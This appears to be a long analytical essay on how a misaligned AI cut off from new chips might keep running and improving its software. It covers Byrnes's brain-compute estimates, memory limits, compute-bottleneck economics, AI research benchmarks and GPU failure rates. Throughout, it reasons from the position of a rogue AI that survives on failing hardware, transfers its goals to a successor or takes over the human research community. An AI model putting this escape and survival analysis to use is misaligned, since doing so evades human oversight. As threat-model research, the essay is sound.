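Byrnes (2023) uses the same kind of count in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* and arrives at a lower figure. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, a top graphics card of the time, is enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he means able to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also assumes that people have known for three years how to build such an AI and have spent that time making it more efficient.

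Byrnes takes the lower figure of 10¹⁴ synapses and allows one operation per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He argues that the true requirement is much smaller, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't have to imitate its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Byrnes guesses that avoiding the simulation saves a factor of 100, and admits that he gives no justification for the number.

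He later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that copied it perfectly struggled on a 3-gigahertz PC, while programs that ran the same games well enough had worked on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The difference is 120-fold, close to his guess, though the factor for a brain could be different. Without the saving, the requirement is only about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and an RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³.

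Byrnes estimates that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds about 10¹¹ bits of knowledge, or roughly 10 gigabytes. That is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He supposes that about a tenth of the cortex mainly holds the kind of knowledge found in a 2022 language model, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He thinks this would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits, judging by the size of those models, and multiplies by ten to cover the whole cortex. As a check, he notes that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about the same total. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of an AI's knowledge 100 times a second if that knowledge took up 10 gigabytes.

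In 2024 Byrnes called the 10-gigabyte figure a mistake. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, a man who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books, and he now prefers a limit of 100 gigabytes. He kept his original probabilities, but the correction noticeably weakens the case. A hundred gigabytes does not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes, and even if it did, reading it all would take a tenth of a second. The conclusion then depends more on his separate argument that most memories are dormant at any moment. People often need a hint before they remember something, which suggests that the brain doesn't search everything it knows for each thought. An AI that worked this way could leave most of its knowledge in the PC's ordinary memory or on a disk.

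In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes expects the most dangerous AI to come from a new approach that learns more like a brain. He expects such an AI to need perhaps one chip or less for each human equivalent. A misaligned language model could not shrink itself to that size by distillation. It would have to invent the new approach or wait for someone else to, and then either trust the new system or find a way to transfer its goals to it.

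### Objections about hardware and memory traffic

In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, one reader objects that brains and GPUs suit different kinds of calculation. Neurons in the cortex connect to only a small share of their neighbours, but a GPU reaches its top speed only on dense blocks of numbers. A GPU imitating the cortex would therefore have to process many zeros, which raises the requirement to about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

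The same reader thinks memory bandwidth is also a problem. A GPU works well when it can apply each number it reads to many inputs at once, but a single mind supplies only one stream of input. Each operation would therefore need about one byte of fresh data, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second in total. An RTX 4090 can read 10¹² bytes a second, so the AI would need 100 of them. The same limit leaves an H100's arithmetic units idle when it generates text for one user.

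A computer engineer who works on inference chips made a separate, larger estimate. It assumed 68 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 1,000 updates a second. The arithmetic would need about 17 H100s, but storing one byte per connection takes 68 terabytes, which the engineer estimated would require about 960 data-centre GPUs.

Byrnes replies that both counts assume a chip must copy the brain's wiring. If 1,000 calculations use the same fact, the brain may need 1,000 synapses for it, while a chip can store the fact once and read it repeatedly. Cortical neurons also form groups of about 100, and a programmer might be able to replace each group with one simple unit.

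The first reader answers that fast, energy-efficient circuits tend to be large, and that compressing them makes each calculation longer. This is a good general principle, but Byrnes doubts that it explains the size of the brain. He compares GPT-3 with the tenth of the cortex that does similar work. One forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 take about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. By his figures, that part of the cortex uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought, so GPT-3, the more compact system, needs less arithmetic. The comparison is very loose, since it treats the two passes through GPT-3 as equivalent to a human thought.

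Another commenter, hold_my_fish, says that Byrnes nearly assumes his conclusion when he takes a 2022 language model to contain everything that human-level language ability requires. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because models that fit on one gaming card have since matched OpenAI's o1 on PhD-level science questions. But those models don't match the best models on everything, and science questions test only a small part of what a brain does.

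If Byrnes is right that an AI needs only the brain's functions and not its wiring, the estimates of 100 or 960 GPUs are too high. Even 960 GPUs would be a small part of one large data centre, so the exact number matters little for running a single copy of the AI, but it matters a lot for running a million. Copies of a language model can share one set of weights, so extra copies need little additional hardware. But a brain-like AI would keep changing its weights as it learned, so copies with different experiences might each need their own set.

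### Whether anyone could find the algorithm

The brain is proof that some efficient way of thinking exists, but an AI might not find it before running out of chips. Carlsmith warns that the right software may be very hard to create. Byrnes's own list of doubts begins with a similar concern, that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses, make up for it with far more hardware, and still not have found the principle several years later.

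The most extreme estimate is from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggests in a discussion that Byrnes quotes that a superintelligence could probably get human-level thought to run on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. He also wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though he thinks it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to get close. An AI whose hardware lasts a decade or two couldn't wait that long, but it might work much faster than people do.

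Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a much higher requirement. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts was that an AI equal to humans would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 300 H100s, five years after the first such AI appeared. Byrnes considers this too high by a factor of at least 3,000. He suspects the forecasters were imagining a scaled-up language model, which could pass the question's test without being able to do original science. If so, the two estimates are for different kinds of AI, and the forecasters' estimate may be more relevant to an AI that already exists as a language model.

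### The memory that knowledge takes up

An AI must store the facts it needs but can't work out, such as the layout of a particular factory or the names of the people who run it. A memory of K bits can be in only 2^K different states, so nothing can reliably recall more than K bits of incompressible information from it. Byrnes applies a limit of this kind to the 286 processor, which can address only 16 megabytes. He doubts that a mind equal to a human's could manage with so little stored knowledge, or that such a slow chip could work out the rest when needed.

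Language models store far less than this limit allows. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of factual information each model could reproduce. Models that had seen each fact about 1,000 times stored around two bits per parameter, and those that had seen it 100 times stored about one. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

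In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is higher than the earlier figure but consistent with it, because it counts everything a model memorises, including information the model can't produce in answer to a question.

At two bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could store up to 250 gigabytes of facts, while a 30-billion-parameter student could store only 7.5. If the large model held anywhere near 250 gigabytes, the student could not retain most of its rarer knowledge. Storing Byrnes's 10 to 100 gigabytes would take 40 to 400 billion parameters, or 40 to 400 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits each. Even the lower figure would not fit on an RTX 4090. A better design might store knowledge more densely, but by at most a factor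 of four, because an 8-bit parameter can't hold more than 8 bits.

The limit applies to total storage, and an AI can keep most of its knowledge outside the chip. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud et al., DeepMind, 2022) describes an early example, a model that looked up similar passages in a database of 2 trillion tokens while it predicted text. With 25 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, it performed about as well on a standard collection of text, although some of the benefit came from copying passages that overlapped with the test.

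Slow storage is less of an obstacle to looking up text than to reading weights. A flash card is far too slow to supply a large model's weights for every token. A 4-terabyte card could hold roughly a trillion tokens of plain text, but a lookup reads only a few pages. The model must then process those pages, which takes some arithmetic and cache space.

But a database can't replace everything in the weights. The model has to know enough to search for the right thing, and to notice connections between facts that don't appear together in any one document. Practical skill is even harder to look up, as the chip industry's reliance on apprenticeship suggests. External storage should therefore help a lot with the knowledge tests on which the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model fell behind, and probably less with the hardest agent tasks. Nobody knows how small a model could be if it could look up every fact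 it needed.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two matrices, each split into four blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to smaller blocks, his method needs about n^2.81 operations. Over the following decades, mathematicians lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected the minimum to be 2.

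The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, which means that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI published an AI-generated proof in October 2026 that methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 2.25, and another in November that no method can have a lower exponent. Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt the computer-checked proof of the exponent in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, and it passed two separate checkers. The paper also gives a limit for every matrix size, which the computer check does not cover. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

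The matrices in a large language model are often around 10,000 numbers wide. At that size, n³ is 10¹², a thousand times n^2.25, which is 10⁹. If the paper's limit for particular sizes is right, multiplying two such matrices takes at least 5 × 10⁸ multiplications or divisions, so no method could reduce the n³ count by more than a factor of 2,000. With an exponent of 2 instead of 2.25, the difference from n³ would have been 10,000-fold.

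An AI is very unlikely to come close to these savings. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become extremely large, and it ignores constant factors. A method that takes K × n^2.25 operations needs fewer than the ordinary one at this size only if K is below 1,000. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit method and calls it "galactic" because its constants are enormous.

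The reason is visible in how the method works. It obtains c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications, by arranging for most of the intermediate terms to cancel and fitting an extra result into the gap they leave. It then combines many such savings, and reaches any exponent above:

$$\frac{3}{2} \cdot \frac{\log\left(1 + 3/(c-1)\right)}{\log\left(1 + 2/c\right)}$$

For c = 2, the exponent is 3, no better than the ordinary method. It falls to about 2.37 at c = 10 and 2.26 at c = 100, and approaches 2.25 only as c grows without limit. Getting closer to 2.25 requires a larger and more elaborate construction. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives an explicit algorithm. Someone may yet find a practical algorithm, but Maier expects no change to practical computing from the November result.

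Even a practical method for faster multiplication would do little for an AI that ran only a few copies. A chip generating text for one user spends nearly all its time reading weights from memory, so even a thousandfold saving in arithmetic would hardly speed it up. Faster multiplication would help with training and with serving hundreds of requests together, where arithmetic takes up more of the time.

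The lower limit applies to exact multiplication of any two matrices, so it doesn't set a minimum for AI either. A model doesn't need exact answers, and it doesn't need to handle every possible matrix. Quantized models already round their numbers, and Kimi-K2.5 skips most of its weights for each token. A new kind of AI might use far fewer matrices, or none.

How the result came about may matter more to a misaligned AI than the result itself. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson had never expected a lower limit above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in the field. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that such questions are now simply being answered, after decades in which clues arrived slowly. So a human guess that some algorithm is a century away deserves less trust than it did in 2023. But unlike a proof,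 which can be checked by reasoning alone, a new learning algorithm has to be tested in experiments, which require chips.

### Proved limits, estimates and guesses

The limits differ a great deal in how much support they have:

| Limit | Size | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for incompressible knowledge | At least one bit per bit, counting disks | Proved |
| Exponent of exact matrix multiplication | 9/4 | Proved, with a computer check |
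| Exact product of two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices | At least 5 × 10⁸ multiplications or divisions | Derived in OpenAI's paper, without a computer check |
| Energy to erase a bit at body temperature | About 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules | Established physics |
| Knowledge per parameter | About 2 to 3.6 bits | Measured in small models of current designs |
| Arithmetic that would match the brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Estimated, and possibly far more than necessary |
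| Human-level AI on one gaming card | About 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and up to 100 gigabytes | Informed guess |
| Human-level AI on a 1995 home computer | A few megabytes of memory | Guess |

None of the proved limits would stop an AI that has even a few working GPUs. Rejecting the efficiency reply because of a hardware floor therefore means relying on the estimates, which mostly describe how much hardware would be enough rather than the minimum needed. Relying on the low guesses to support the reply would be just as risky, since they assume an algorithm that nobody has published.

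Until it finds a more efficient design, an AI built like today's models needs, in practice, enough chips to hold its weights. For Kimi-K2.5, that means eight H100s, or perhaps four if the weights are compressed further.

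## Whether AI could keep improving its software on a fixed stock of chips

Finding a more efficient design takes research, which competes with everyday work for the same chips. When the stock is fixed or shrinking, the number of chips left for research could therefore change a lot. Suppose an AI has 100 chips and uses 80 for everyday work and 20 for research. If ten chips fail and the everyday work can't shrink, research loses half its chips. If instead no chips fail and a software improvement lets the everyday work run on a quarter fewer chips, that frees 20 chips and doubles the number available for research.

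### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists who study this question treat research as a process with two inputs. Labour covers the thinking, such as choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Experimental compute is what the tests run on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two in a standard formula:

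$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

F is effective research effort, K is experimental compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent.

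As an example, let K and L both start at 1 with equal weights, and let labour grow tenfold while compute stays fixed. With easy substitution (σ = 2), effort rises 4.3-fold:

$$F = \left(0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{10}\right)^2 \approx 4.3$$

With hard substitution (σ = 0.5), it rises only 1.8-fold:

$$F = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

A hundredfold increase in labour gives an effort of 30 in the easy case and 1.98 in the hard one, where effort cannot exceed 2 however much labour is added. Effort has a ceiling like this whenever σ is below 1.

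An AI's labour is copies of the AI working as researchers, and these run on chips too. If half the chips in both uses fail, the formula halves the effort whatever σ is. Easy substitution helps only if the AI can get more or better thinking out of the remaining chips.

Whitfill and Wu then relate effort to progress:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

A is the quality of the algorithms, Ȧ is how fast it improves, θ is a constant, and λ allows for waste when many researchers work in parallel. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. Whitfill and Wu ask when AI research would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which better algorithms speed up the search for still better ones without limit. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which may well be true. If σ is below 1, it requires φ alone to exceed 1. They find that implausible,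 because an unchanging team of humans could then produce an explosion too.

Software progress wouldn't have to accelerate to help an AI that is losing chips. Suppose that φ is 0, λ is 1 and research effort stays constant, and that algorithms start out improving at the threefold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from market prices. After ten years they would be about 12 times as efficient. A steady threefold rate would make them 59,000 times as efficient, but the smaller gain would still let an AI do the same work on about a twelfth of the chips. Most of the published debate is about whether progress would accelerate, and a sceptic could be right that it wouldn't without refuting the efficiency reply.

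### Disagreement about the compute bottleneck

No one has measured σ for AI research directly. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, begins with an objection from Epoch AI, which borrowed an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that value would cap AI software progress at about six times its present speed, even with unlimited labour. Other economic estimates imply caps from about 2 to 100 times the present speed.

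Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher cap in AI research. The economic estimates mostly come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, so applying them to a thousandfold change is very speculative. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher matched the best at their company instead of the typical one. Over longer periods, industries also tend to reorganise around whichever input is abundant.

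The caps also assume that labour and compute start with equal weight. If compute's weight were only a fifth, an elasticity of 0.7 would allow a speed-up of more than fortyfold. There is little reason to think the weights are equal now, when companies have been adding compute much faster than researchers.

Davidson's most useful point for an AI short of chips is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If the AI's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments at the same level of ability on the same hardware. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and that those grow as the models do. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over ten years, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a decent answer, but total compute and research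 staff both grew enormously in those years, and either could have made up for the drop in large experiments.

Davidson prefers values of σ between about 0.83 and 1. Across that range, a tenfold increase in labour raises effort 2.8- to 3.2-fold, so the exact value hardly matters until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. An AI trying to offset failing chips would need a far smaller increase.

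Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data on wages, headcounts, compute prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this pattern they estimated σ = 2.58, which would mean that compute can easily substitute for labour.

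Their other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the frontier:

$$E = x \cdot \frac{K_{\text{res}}}{K_{\text{tra}}}$$

K_res is research compute, K_tra is the compute that trains the company's main models, and x is the saving from using smaller experiments. If researchers can learn enough from runs a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. Models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

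So the same data support opposite conclusions, and neither is very secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, while Davidson thinks it fell sharply. Whitfill and Wu warn that the pessimistic estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The optimistic estimate dropped to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it falls on the other side of the threshold between unlimited gains and a ceiling.

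Even if the pessimistic version is right, it threatens an AI's growth more than its survival. E depends on research compute relative to the size of the main training run. If an AI loses half its chips but aims for a successor that takes half as much compute to train, it can still run as many experiments near the successor's size as before.

Work from 2026 has made the models more detailed but has not settled the value of σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shortages of human labour, experimental compute, inference compute and training compute, any of which could hold research back. An AI with few chips might face the last three at once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour could replace human labour but deliberately leaves out bottlenecks in experimental and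 training compute, so its conclusions apply best to a developer with plenty of chips.

### Savings that AI systems have already found

AI systems have been finding efficiency gains since at least 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to score them. Whitfill and Wu cite its best-known contribution to AI research, a 1% cut in the time needed to train a language model. That is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but for an AI losing chips, it would only make up for the failure of one training chip in a hundred.

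A public contest called the NanoGPT speed-run gives a longer record of progress on fixed hardware. Entrants compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a target loss on eight H100s in the shortest time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold gain. Fairly ordinary work (tuning, new software libraries and moderately difficult adaptations) accounts for a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of 1.5.

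This is some evidence for the efficiency reply, but the starting point was slow, and the contest doesn't count the chips entrants used to test their ideas. Techniques taken directly from outside papers and libraries contributed a factor of 6.7. An AI that had wrecked or taken over the human research community would lose that supply of ideas unless it could replace it.

By April 2026, four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a human. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. None of the four introduced a deep new idea, but most recent human records didn't either.

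Agents working alone on the speed-run did less well. Starting from a March 2026 record, agents based on GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced only gains that disappeared on retesting. Those based on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but beyond roughly $3,000 of spending, human experts would have achieved more for the same money. Experts need about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so the agents matched them for only about one percentage point. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. Each agent had constant access to four H100 servers and probably used them wastefully, which an AI short of chips could not do.

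Newer models do better, at least with human help. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot tested the models as assistants, so it does not show how much either could do without a person.

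### Getting more from each experiment

If experimental compute is the bottleneck, an AI's best option is to waste less of it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill, which they call experimental research taste. The model being tested chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time within 120 hours overall. The eight tasks include selecting training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts.

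Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and budgets. The best human attempt on each task served as the baseline. If that attempt needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 10 to reach the same score, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Scores at the end of the full budget have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a good solution, while their best solutions have improved at a steadier rate.

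A multiplier of 2.3 measures a saving in time, because each attempt used one chip and ran one experiment at a time. It does not mean that an AI could do the same research with fewer than half the chips. The budget also excludes the chips that the AI itself runs on, which would have to come from the same fixed stock as those used for experiments. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, of which at most $100 paid for 40 hours of H100 time. The other $182 went on running the models, and would rent an H100 for another 73 hours at the same price. This overstates the hardware involved, because model prices include profit, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that better reuse of stored text could cut part of the cost about fivefold.

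In one side experiment, they did not let Opus 5.0 sit idle during an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens of reasoning. It then used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost was 53% higher. The interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the improvement may not be real. If it is, more reasoning can replace some experiments, at a higher total cost.

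An AI could also skip an experiment if it could predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to use earlier attempts to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

The tasks were easier than real research in an important way, because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Models also judged noise less well than the strongest experts, who measured the variation between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and an AI with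 few chips would have an incentive to make the same mistake.

None of the 540 classified model submissions contained an invented component, meaning one with no precedent in the literature. The human submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not have required invention, whereas developing the kind of brain-like design Byrnes expects probably would.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, AI can keep accelerating algorithmic progress by itself only if the logarithm of research effort rises by more than 0.154 for each point on Epoch AI's index of AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a rise of only about 0.09 from reported productivity gains, but they left research taste for later work. Taste might add 0.151, which would be enough for most plausible values of the model's other main parameter if AI does all the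 research, as an AI working without people would have to. It would not be enough if a third of research spending still went to humans and experiments took more than about 30%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this estimate a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on single-chip tasks carries over to frontier research.

### METR's findings on AI research skills

Broader tests show the same difference between well-defined problems and open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated time horizons for METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder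 tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

Making software more efficient mostly involves that kind of work. Models did worse on the tasks in the same report that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also seem to find it hard to choose research directions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues had six models write over 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models did well on broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. Matching published work is an imperfect test, though, because a good idea might be one that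 nobody else had.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Horizons on everyday company work may be shorter still. According to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as figures from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from inside Google, all at an 80% success rate.

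METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

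Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. More importantly for an AI with a fixed stock of chips, Anthropic was still adding compute, so a bottleneck that appears only when compute stops growing would not have shown up. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI researchers to be good enough in 2027 for a company to do without human ones. If they are right, skilled labour could soon become abundant while chips remain scarce, and the value of σ would matter far more than it does today.

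### Research while chips are failing

All of these studies used plentiful, working hardware, and none measured progress while researchers were losing chips. A shrinking stock of chips would change which research an AI could do and the best time to do it.

The AI would have to run its large experiments first, while it still had enough working chips. Small experiments may not reveal gains that grow with scale, and Forethought points out that they also make it harder to notice a new method's advantage over a well-tuned old one. As its chips failed, the AI would therefore need better judgement to recognise a good idea, and would have fewer chances to repeat a test. Losing chips partway through a long series of experiments would also set the AI back more than the lost computing time suggests, because each experiment builds on the results of the one before.

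An AI could do other research with only one or two chips, such as testing quantization settings, faster inference code or better ways to fine-tune a small model. A program's speed is easy to check, and current models do best on these kinds of problems. The savings would be limited, especially for an AI that already runs at four bits and is closer to the minimum hardware it needs, but the AI could use each improvement immediately on the chips it still had.

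## How long chips last, and how long software gains could offset their loss

An AI cut off from new chips can benefit from better software only while it still has working hardware. Heninger estimated that GPUs last about 5 to 7 years, but other estimates run from one year to more than eight. They differ so much partly because some people count crashes that a restart fixes, some count permanent failures, and some count the point at which a GPU costs more in electricity than its output is worth. Only permanent failures shrink the AI's stock of chips.

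### Interruptions and dead chips

The best-known failure record covers Meta's training of the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 58.7% of them caused by GPU problems. If each of those problems had destroyed a different GPU, Meta would have been losing about 10% of its GPUs a year. AFP's news report *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) gives an annual failure rate of 9%, which probably comes from a similar calculation.

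But many of the faults that interrupt large training runs disappear after a restart, so an interruption doesn't necessarily mean a chip is lost. The GPUs in these runs work in step, so one fault can stop them all. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a ByteDance system that detected 38,236 explicit failures on 9,600 GPUs in three months, about four per GPU. The system still spent 97% of the time on productive training, which would have been impossible if each failure had permanently disabled a chip.

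*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that a restart resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. The other failures needed a reset, a repair or a replacement, so some of those GPUs also returned to service.

An AI that had stopped training would mostly be running models, and the failure record for that work looks better than the record for training. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) covers 18 weeks of failures in a commercial service. Most were hangs, memory shortages or software errors that left the GPUs usable. Faults that required a GPU reset were rare.

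Operators can also reduce the rate of interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a newer Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate was 3.8, counting eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU processors had been the leading cause, but their share fell to 7.4% after Meta fixed particular faults and isolated bad GPUs more aggressively. A few machines often cause many of the interruptions. For example, Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

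Memory is now the leading cause of Meta's interruptions, at 22.9%. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for a university system with 1,168 GPUs, where memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware. The two results may be compatible, because the university's figures come mainly from older and less heavily used chips. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as A100s, the previous generation.

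Some records are less encouraging for an AI without human help. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. If no failed hardware recovered or was repaired, 22 to 46% of the hardware would be lost within a year. Even simple faults need attention. On the university system, one memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring triggered a reset.

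*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on old chips. The researchers bought 128 used V100s, a GPU Nvidia launched three generations before the B200, and ran them for a year in servers made entirely of second-hand parts. Only eight of the 58 incidents were true hardware failures, and only one of those was a GPU failure. That is less than 1% of the GPUs in a year, although one failure is too few to establish a rate. The researchers had also stress-tested the chips beforehand and removed the weak ones, which an AI could do too.

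### Early failure, random failure and wear-out

Early failures come from defects in manufacture or installation, and they become rarer as the weak units drop out. Random failures happen at about the same rate at any age. Wear-out becomes more likely with age, as heat and electric current slowly degrade the parts. The Weibull distribution, a standard formula for lifetimes, can describe all of these patterns:

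$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\eta)^k}$$

S(t) is the share of chips still working after t years. The scale η is the age by which 63% have failed. The failure rate falls with age if the shape k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. With a shape of 4 and a scale of ten years, 80% of the failures happen between about 6 and 12 years.

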